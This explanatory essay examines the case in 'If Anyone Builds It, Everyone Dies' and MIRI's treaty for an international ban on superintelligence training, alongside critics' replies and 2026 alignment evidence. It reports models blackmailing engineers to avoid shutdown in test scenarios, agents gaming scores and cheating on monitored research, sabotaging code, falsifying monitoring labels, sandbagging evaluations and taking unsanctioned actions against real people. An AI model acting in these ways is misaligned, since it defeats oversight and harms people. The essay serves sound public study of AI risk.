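# Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" argues that only an international ban on training would be enough

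## The book, its claim and the terms it uses

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, which is AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die, and that the only adequate response is an international treaty that halts the work everywhere. Little, Brown and Company published the book on 16 September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller with mixed reviews.

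Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then began to worry that future systems could become superintelligent and dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on identifying and managing that risk, at first mainly by researching how to design AI that stays friendly to humans. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. Soares, its president, has worked in the field for more than a decade and was previously at Microsoft and Google. MIRI's Technical Governance Team works out how a ban could operate in practice.

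The book has three parts. Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that present methods produce AI with drives that nobody chose, and then tell a fictional story in which such an AI defeats humanity (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). The last part, chapters 10 to 14, is about what people can do. Chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", covers what makes an engineering problem hard and what earlier hard problems can teach. *Resources for Chapter 10*, a page on the book's website, answers follow-up questions. In chapter 11, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", Yudkowsky and Soares assess how ready AI companies are to control a superintelligence and whether AI could solve the problem for us. They reply to further grounds for optimism in *Resources for Chapter 11*. Chapter 12, "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", covers how scientists, engineers and policymakers talk about the danger and,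 according to *Resources for Chapter 12*, which benefits people expect to outweigh it. Yudkowsky and Soares make their proposal in chapter 13, "Shut It Down", and in *Resources for Chapter 13* they call a long global ban "the only real path forward". In chapter 14 they ask whether it is too late and what readers can do.

### Training, chips and algorithms

A modern AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. The weights start as random values, so the first outputs are useless. An automated process then gives the model an example from the training data and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the correct output more probable. After billions of repetitions, the model reliably gives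 good outputs. Developers first train a model on a very large general dataset, which they call pre-training. Any later training is called post-training and adapts the model to particular tasks or kinds of behaviour.

Nobody writes the behaviour of such a model line by line, as a programmer does with ordinary software. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give the model a chosen goal either. Alignment is the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, even once it is more capable than they are. In the chapter 10 resources, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the task for superintelligence as getting useful work from the system reliably and without a catastrophe.

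Inference means running a finished model to get outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training a model takes much more hardware than running it, so a government can forbid new training and still let people use existing models. For the same reason, a ban would be weak if it came late. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a longer page on the website, that people could easily copy and distribute an AI able to do AI research, and might need little hardware to run it.

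The standard measure of a training run is FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. NVIDIA's H100, among the most common AI chips in mid-2025, costs around $30,000 and performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Treaty drafters use the H100 as a unit, so a group of chips with ten times its speed counts as ten H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 at full speed would need about 128 years for this, and 10,000 of them would need just under five days, though in practice chips run well below full speed.

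AI chips are processors optimised for this kind of arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that they deliver tens to thousands of times the performance of a standard processor on AI work. To train a leading model, companies run them for months in data centres, the largest of which held hundreds of thousands of chips in 2025. That much expensive equipment, drawing that much power, is hard to hide, so every version of the proposed ban starts with hardware.

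AI progress comes partly from hardware and partly from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that produce a more capable model with the same computation or an equally capable one with less. Yudkowsky and Soares cite FlashAttention, which arranges certain calculations to suit the design of the chips, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a subset of their parameters for each word they process. Because of such improvements, any fixed limit on FLOP becomes less protective over time. A model trained just under the limit in five years will probably be more capable than one trained just under it now.

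"Exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks" is a poor test for an inspector, who couldn't apply it until the system existed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. An inspector would therefore only have to establish the size of a training run, not its purpose or the model's abilities. Scher and colleagues also want the halt to take effect before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level in all cognitive domains, becomes able to automate AI research. They think such systems could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

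### The documents and their dates

Yudkowsky published an earlier version of the argument in TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. States would track every AI chip sold and cap the computation used in training, then lower the cap over the years to offset better algorithms. The later proposals are considerably more intrusive than this one because they all add a ban on research.

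MIRI staff were already working on a treaty when the book came out. Scher (2025) presented the proposal as work in progress in a seminar talk on 27 August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book for general readers and put further detail in its online resources, including chapter-by-chapter answers to objections and the annotated draft treaty. They write that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that the draft's numbers are best guesses.

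Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Technical Governance Team published the fuller proposal as a report in November 2025. Here, "the draft agreement" means the report's treaty text and commentary. Its appendices cover how to find existing chips and how states could build up to a full halt in stages. In May 2026 the institute published MIRI's *Summary*, an informal and much shorter account of the report, which is over fifty pages long. A sixteen-page version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 15 July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

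The website treaty and the draft agreement have the same limits on training and on unmonitored chips, and their chip limit is twice the one that Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in the book. They differ on who is in charge. The website treaty sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with an executive council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which decides mostly by majority. In the draft agreement, the council initially consists of the United States and China, which must both agree. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own, which it could not do under the website treaty.

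### The argument in four premises

The case for a ban can be laid out as follows:

1. A superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.
2. Researchers will not solve alignment before someone can build a superintelligence.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which system will cross the line.
4. One builder anywhere in the world is enough.

Therefore governments must halt development early, worldwide and with enforcement.

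The first premise is the conclusion of the book's earlier chapters and the starting point of its last part. The premise is narrower than the book's title suggests. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the website's appeal for a demonstration in Washington, Yudkowsky and Soares limit it to systems built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and on anything like the present understanding of AI. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they write that humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI, but that for now it makes no difference who is in charge because nobody knows how to do it safely.

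Scher and colleagues use a weaker first premise. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and argue that even this is far beyond what governments accept elsewhere. Nuclear regulators impose strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill vastly fewer people. A government could therefore find the book much too confident and still have a reason to consider the treaty. But it would have to weigh the ban's drawbacks against a probability of extinction, which someone who accepts the book's stronger premise hardly needs to do.

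The second premise is that making superhuman AI safe will take longer than building it. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 capabilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could well take at least half as long, or some thirty years. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI that automates AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. If alignment can instead be solved within a few years, ordinary regulation might be enough to make companies apply the solution.

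The third premise is the reason for acting early. In the list of questions for chapter 13, Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. If a threshold were known, governments could let companies develop AI up to a safe distance from it and collect the benefits on the way. They accept that the ban therefore has to be very broad, and write in the longer page on shutting down development that it essentially means stopping AI research and development entirely. Many of the systems it prevents would have been harmless. They also have a practical reason for haste, which would hold even if the threshold were known. Chips keep spreading and algorithms keep improving, so each year of delay leaves more equipment to find and reduces the amount needed to build something dangerous.

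The fourth premise is why the ban has to be worldwide. A country can protect its people from many dangerous products by banning them at home, but a superintelligence built abroad would still kill them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The ban also has to be enforced for the same reason, since a single holdout would undo everyone else's restraint. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* Yudkowsky and Soares expect states that understand the danger to join willingly, but they want every state monitored and, as a last resort, force used against any state that goes ahead.

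Critics mostly dispute the premises. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the central thesis unproven and names three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The question about overthrowing humanity concerns the first premise. The other two bear on whether alignment will come in time, and the last also bears on whether there will be clear warnings before the line is crossed.

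### Necessary and sufficient

The four premises support only the claim that the ban is necessary, meaning that nothing less will prevent the catastrophe. They do not support the separate claim that it would be sufficient, meaning that a ban, once in place, would stop superintelligence. All four could be true and hidden data centres, better algorithms or a determined state could still make every ban fail. A ban could also be workable but unnecessary, if companies were able to align their systems in time.

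Scher and colleagues claim both that a halt is necessary and that their proposal would be sufficient, with different degrees of confidence. They call a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risks of misalignment and AI takeover. They say their proposal would be technically enough to forestall superintelligence "if implemented today", but that advances in AI capabilities or methods could weaken it and the political will for it does not yet exist. They first wrote this in November 2025 and repeated the sentence in the abstract of the 2026 proceedings version, but the passage of eight months matters because the claim depends on the proposal being implemented "today".

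Yudkowsky and Soares are emphatic that a ban is needed, but they present their detailed measures as first-draft ideas for experts to criticise. The Decoder, in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, quotes Yudkowsky telling the New York Times that anything short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". Though he considers a treaty necessary, he wrote in a March 2023 addendum to his TIME article that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal.

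Even a ban that worked perfectly would only delay superintelligence. It would leave alignment unsolved, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that monitoring cannot last forever. They suggest that eighty years without superintelligence might well be enough. Both the amount of time humanity needs and the claim that it needs a ban depend on how hard alignment is.

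## Can alignment be solved before superintelligence arrives?

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky wrote that human scientists might overcome every difficulty on the list if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He expects them to have neither. In chapter 10 of the book, he and Soares explain why there would be no retries, and in chapter 11 why they expect the AI companies' plans to fail.

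### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone and cannot stop its developers from changing its goals. In the second, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Developers have to do all their testing Before, but the alignment they achieve has to hold After, when a serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

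An AI's good behaviour before it is able to take over is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards, because an AI that cannot take over has nothing to gain by trying. The chapter 10 resources illustrate this with a co-worker called Bob. Someone who wants to make Bob dictator of a country could first make him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still overpower him and refuse him the real job, so he would have good reason to behave. Once he was the real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament. Barak (2025) disputes this example in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

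To learn whether an AI would take over if it could, researchers might try reading its internal states, or running it in a simulation where it believes it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking will change as it becomes superintelligent. Researchers could fully test such a theory only by giving a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over.

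### Space probes, reactors and computer security

In chapter 10 Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment with three kinds of engineering. Space probes are the closest match to alignment's single attempt, because engineers test them on Earth and cannot reach them after launch. In 2026 Yudkowsky illustrated this with two NASA missions. NASA lost contact with one of them, the $813 million Mars Observer, in 1993, 330 days into its flight and three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry very well, but no test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months.

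The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, so engineers had a way to correct mistakes. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another. A plan to correct a superintelligence after its release has the same weakness, because it works only as long as the AI accepts corrections.

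Nuclear reactors illustrate two further difficulties, speed and a narrow margin for error. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and grows if it causes more than one. In uranium fuel, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons appear after a delay, typically of several seconds. While the average stays between 1 and roughly 1.0065, growth depends on these late neutrons, and operators have time to respond. Above that, power can multiply many times within a second. Reactors of the Chernobyl type ran for years before one exploded during a safety test. Their designers had a written theory of why they were safe, and Yudkowsky thinks AI developers have no comparable theory.

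The counterpart in AI would be a system that improves AI research, so that each generation produces the next one faster. Barak doubts that this would happen too fast for people to react. If one model took eight months to train its successor, the successor took four months to train the next, and the time kept halving, the whole infinite series would still last sixteen months. He considers even that optimistic because better hardware takes time to build. Sixteen months is long enough for people to notice what is happening, though perhaps not to solve a research problem.

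In computer security, engineers also face an intelligent opponent. A program that handles all but one in a billion inputs correctly is reliable enough for ordinary users, but an attacker will look for the one it mishandles. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would likewise search for the circumstances in which its makers' safeguards fail. Developers cannot yet close such gaps even against human opponents. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still fairly easily write prompts that get leading models to produce what their developers tried to prevent. The comparison applies only if the AI already wants something its makers do not, so it helps explain why a misaligned system is hard to contain but is little evidence that a system will be misaligned. Barak draws a different lesson from software. Nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows, with its tens of millions of lines of code,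 and people keep finding flaws in it, yet Microsoft can shape it and the public can use it.

Barak also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents but leave out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came back safely. That is a fair objection if the comparisons are meant to estimate the probability of failure. The comparisons are more useful for showing what success required. When engineers got a probe right on the first attempt, they had a strong theory of the system and had tested most of its parts. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI has no such theory.

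### Learning from earlier failures

Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks developers will get many attempts at alignment. He expects capabilities to grow gradually through a long sequence of models, which companies will use for increasingly long and important tasks. If a tendency to pursue hidden goals develops, it should appear first in models that are bad at hiding it. He and his colleagues have observed some covert behaviour in current systems. Developers would get no warning only if a model cared solely about an eventual takeover, treated later models as allies and concealed its aims perfectly for several generations. Many copies from competing companies will be running at once, and Barak expects at least some to give themselves away. But he writes that humanity could still miss all of its many chances.

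Yudkowsky replied under Barak's review that gradual progress does not remove the need to generalise from failures that people survive to failures that they don't. In a longer answer in 2026, he also suggested the name "irretrievability", which people might find harder to misread. He accepts that developers learn from weaker systems and denies ever having said that they should work from pure theory, but he argues that a large enough failure cannot be undone, however many small ones came first.

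Yudkowsky's main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 with the lessons of the First World War in mind. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross it, giving France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed quickly enough to defeat France before it could use what it was learning. The invasion was gradual and France could have survived the loss of any one battle, but it could not refight the war. Yudkowsky adds that safe experiments are unrepresentative because they are safe, and compares them to lending someone ten dollars to test whether to trust them with a billion.

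This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that gradual progress makes alignment an ordinary engineering problem. It does not show that the attempt will fail, since each side in a war also gets only one attempt, and one of them often wins. Yudkowsky and Barak disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones, and historical examples cannot settle that.

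One commenter on Barak's review describes a case in which very little of what researchers learn from weaker models would apply to stronger ones. Suppose AIs can reliably hide their aims once they reach a certain level of capability, but can take over only at a higher level. Researchers could then study hidden aims only in models below the first level, but their methods would have to work all the way up to the second. A co-author of Barak's research on the subject expects something similar in practice, with the observed rate of misbehaviour falling to zero and looking like progress as models get better at recognising tests and companies train away the misbehaviour they see. If so, the early warnings that Barak counts on would stop long before the danger had passed.

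### Truth-seeking, submission and interpretability

A single attempt could still succeed with a good enough plan. Yudkowsky and Soares assess the proposed plans in chapter 11 and defend their conclusions in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page of the book's online resources.

Elon Musk wants his company xAI to build an AI that seeks the truth, and Yudkowsky and Soares object for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire, whether for truth or anything else. When xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk reported that the problem lay deeper in the model and that changing the instructions had not solved it. Second, even if xAI succeeded, a superintelligence that valued truth above everything would have better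 uses for the planet's resources than keeping people healthy and free, since healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes AI that is submissive to people and bound by guardrails. Yudkowsky and Soares find his proposal too vague to criticise closely. Their general objection is that training an AI to behave well while it is weak has little bearing on what it will pursue once it is far more capable. They draw a comparison with human appetites, which led our ancestors to healthy food on the savannah but lead people to Oreos now that factories can make them. They also note that LeCun said in 2023 that nobody would let systems as hard to control as those of the time act freely on the internet. Companies have since turned such systems into agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

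Interpretability research, a subject listed in the chapter 11 resources, is the attempt to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. If it worked well enough, developers could look for a hidden goal directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares object that noticing a bad plan would not enable developers to stop the AI from making such plans. Developers might keep training until they no longer saw signs of bad plans, and so teach the AI to hide those signs.

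Reading a model's internal activity is still an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. They then asked other agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. This result covers one task and one set of tools, but a developer would need interpretability to make this kind of prediction about what a model will do under changed conditions.

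### Having AI do the research

The plan that companies take most seriously is to have AI solve alignment. Developers would first build AI about as good at research as human experts. They would run many copies of it on alignment and use the results to align a somewhat more capable AI, which would then take over the work. OpenAI formed its Superalignment team to pursue this plan but has since disbanded it, and the plan is now a focus of alignment work at Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team, conceded in the chapter "IIIc. Superalignment" of *Situational Awareness* that current techniques will not scale to superhuman systems. He expected easy improvements to solve part of the problem and millions of automated researchers to solve the rest.

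Part of the case for using AI to do alignment research is that human effort alone may not keep up, because AI already helps to build its successors, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) points out.

Scher and colleagues make two objections to relying on early AIs to solve alignment. First, aligning a superintelligence looks difficult, and the earliest human-level AIs may not manage it quickly. More capable AIs would have a better chance, but building them brings on the danger that the research is meant to prevent. Second, either the early AIs must themselves be aligned, or developers must be able to get useful work out of misaligned ones, and Scher and colleagues consider each unlikely and hard to confirm. They concede that the plan might work if companies had a detailed version of it and were far more careful than they are today, but they oppose it as a gamble with too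 much at stake.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that people could not judge an AI's proposals for solving alignment. In their view, a real solution would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made only a little progress in seventy years. An AI able to supply that understanding would also be able to deceive, and its human supervisors could not tell a correct proposal from a flawed one or a trap. If the supervisors rejected every proposal in which they saw a flaw, they would eventually get one too complicated for them to find its flaws. Yudkowsky and Soares think the field already struggles to tell good plans from bad ones, even when the people proposing them are not trying to fool anyone.

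The best reply is that the early AI only has to help align the next, slightly more capable model, not a superintelligence. People can check its proposals by experiment without understanding every step, and they don't have to assume its intentions are good. The "Bumpers" plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog rests on the hypothesis that if an early human-level AI were misaligned enough to cause irrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably detect this in time. Developers could then get by without a deep theory of alignment. On this view, human-level AI is also useful in ways that chapter 11 neglects. Barak objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat AI as either too weak to help much or too clever to trust, when there may be several years in which systems fall between the two.

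The reply answers the objection about ability fairly well, since many small steps are easier than one large one. It answers the objection about trust less well, because every step depends on tests that detect misalignment, and a model that passes them by hiding its aims could give its successor the same aims.

### Evidence from 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that alignment had made little progress. Experiments from 2026 partly test that judgement.

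*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found the year before, in which models in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The experiments, mostly on the older model Claude Sonnet 4, compared kinds of extra training by how often the model misbehaved afterwards in three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

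The obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1 percent. Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations quite unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had set for it, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent.

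In another experiment they trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning (training by reward).

These results count against the broad claim that training a model to behave well in one setting tells developers little about how it will behave in another. Training a model to give advice about other people's dilemmas changed what it did when it faced its own. But all of these tests took place in what the book calls "Before", and Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved and that their methods may become less effective as models improve. They also found an example of the false progress that worries Barak's critics. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic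 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Judged by the blackmail test alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

Anthropic also tested automated alignment research directly. In April it reported an experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways to use a weak AI model as the teacher of a stronger one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

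(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

A score of 0 means that the strong pupil does no better than its teacher, and 100 percent means that it does as well as it would have with good teaching. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, reports that the agents scored 97 percent and far outperformed human researchers. The agents also found ways to game the scoring.

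A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). For each failure, the agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and repeated the process. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, so a method that raised a model's score from 60 to 94 out of 100 would close 85 percent of the gap.

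Anthropic's summary reports results from 26 to 96 percent across the ten failures. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at research. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which matters more than the comparison.

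Anthropic then tried having a weaker AI align a stronger one, the step on which the whole plan depends. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap with just over 2,000 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full procedure, had closed 72 percent.

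That supports the defenders' reply, but how far it meets the objections is less clear. The agents improved scores on failures that people had already identified and learned to measure, mostly using already published methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used a single known technique. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about failures that nobody has a test for, and Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new for a test to exist. Anthropic also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The measurable failures were not solved either, since even the company's full procedure left more than a quarter of the gap open on Opus 4.8.

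The agents needed supervision. A monitor read about 1,600 transcripts of their work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because such attempts still tend to appear in the model's written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models, which are the ones the trust objection is about.

Models also continued to misbehave outside these experiments. In case studies from summer 2026, Anthropic described leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. After incidents involving its own models that year, Anthropic called alignment "unsettled science" and wrote that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance.

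On this evidence, "little progress" is too harsh a description of alignment in 2026, at least for failures that researchers can measure. The second premise of the case for a ban still stands, because it is about whether alignment will be ready in time for systems that can take over, and none of the experiments involved such a system. But the experiments also give no good reason to be nearly certain that alignment won't be ready. A government therefore faces a serious possibility of failure, which is enough to support the weaker argument that Scher and colleagues make but not the confidence of the book's title.

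### What would show alignment catching up

Lower rates of bad behaviour on known tests would be weak evidence of progress on alignment, since developers can train a model to pass them. One commenter on Barak's review asks for either near-zero failure rates on everything from refusals to lying, or a complete understanding of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. Another warns against aiming for near-zero failure, because researchers who do so will mistake falling rates for progress.

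Successful prediction would be more convincing. Researchers could study one generation of models, state in advance how the next will behave in situations it wasn't trained for, and see whether they are right several times in a row. They could also give a model a hidden goal, train it to resist discovery, and ask a separate team to find the goal. Interpretability tools would have to improve such predictions, which they failed to do in work by Karvonen and colleagues. For automated research, agents would need to make progress on a problem that has no ready-made score, and people would need a reliable way to confirm that progress.

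Even a long run of successful predictions would come from models too weak to take over, so some risk would remain when the first model able to do so arrived. The successes would still show that lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, which is the main point in dispute between Barak and Yudkowsky. The results would also have to come quickly, because each test of prediction takes a full generation of models. If companies keep building during the tests, the generation that fails one could be the first able to take over.

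## Would testing, licences and company safety policies be enough?

A government that doubts alignment will be ready in time could still let companies keep building AI and try to stop them before a model becomes dangerous. It could test what each model can do, require a licence to train or release one, or rely on companies' promises to stop at set danger levels. MIRI objects that all three approaches let development continue up to a danger point that nobody knows how to identify, and that competition pushes companies past it.

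### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability evaluation tests how much dangerous work someone could get a model to do. Testers give it tasks such as breaking into a simulated company network, often with its safeguards switched off, and compare the result with a level chosen beforehand. If the model reaches that level, its developer has to add stronger protections or stop. This prevents a catastrophe only if the test shows what the model can really do, the level is well below the point where it would be too late to stop, and the developer acts on the result.

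The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tested these assumptions most publicly in computer security. One of its practice networks, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company, and a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that these two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards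 were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

Testing detected a large jump in ability, as its supporters say it can, and separated the models that had made the jump from one that had not. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience in response, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. But models went from first succeeding on the weak network to reliably succeeding on the hardest one in only about eight months. AISI had expected the new test to last "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

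AISI's forecasts had already proved too low. The institute estimates the length of the longest security tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by a little under three and the second by almost six. Newer models then beat the revised projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

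These errors concerned a skill that AISI measures directly and often. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so testers can discover one only after a developer has trained the model. That is soon enough for most dangers, because the developer can keep the model contained, but it may be too late if the model can escape or deceive its testers. Even current models can do harm during a test. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

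A low score is also hard to interpret. AISI found that agents do better when testers let them use more computation, so a test that allows little computation can underrate a model. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a score may not measure the intended skill. Models might also underperform on purpose if they recognise a test, and AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting such underperformance. Recognition is a realistic possibility, because an open-source agent that AISI placed in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity.

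Even with a perfect test, someone must decide which result should halt development. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, wrote that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework is too permissive, that its indicators are impossible to measure, and that its wording gives the company a way out. The post proposes a halt once a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as judged by an independent body. That would be easier to measure and harder to evade, but someone would still have to guess that two months is a safe limit.

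### Why MIRI rejects waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares think any such guess could be badly wrong, because intelligence may have threshold effects, in which a small change in a system produces a large change in what it can do. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the book's online resources, uses the human brain as its main example. The human brain has the same main structures as a chimpanzee's and grew gradually to three or four times the size, yet only humans have gone to the moon.

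AI developers can scale up their models by a ratio like that quickly. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the next tripling might be decisive, or that a further leap might need a new design and a decade of research. Since nobody knows what made the difference in humans, nobody can examine an AI and tell how far it is from a similar change. AI may also have thresholds of its own. Soares mentions in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that AIs could begin doing AI research and could edit their own code more easily than people can edit their brains.

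Scher compares continued AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver cannot see the edge but knows it is getting closer, so should brake. The comparison assumes that there is a cliff and leaves out the reasons for developing AI. Not knowing where the edge is also doesn't show that it is near. Someone could have made the same argument in 2020, and several generations of models have come out since then without causing human extinction.

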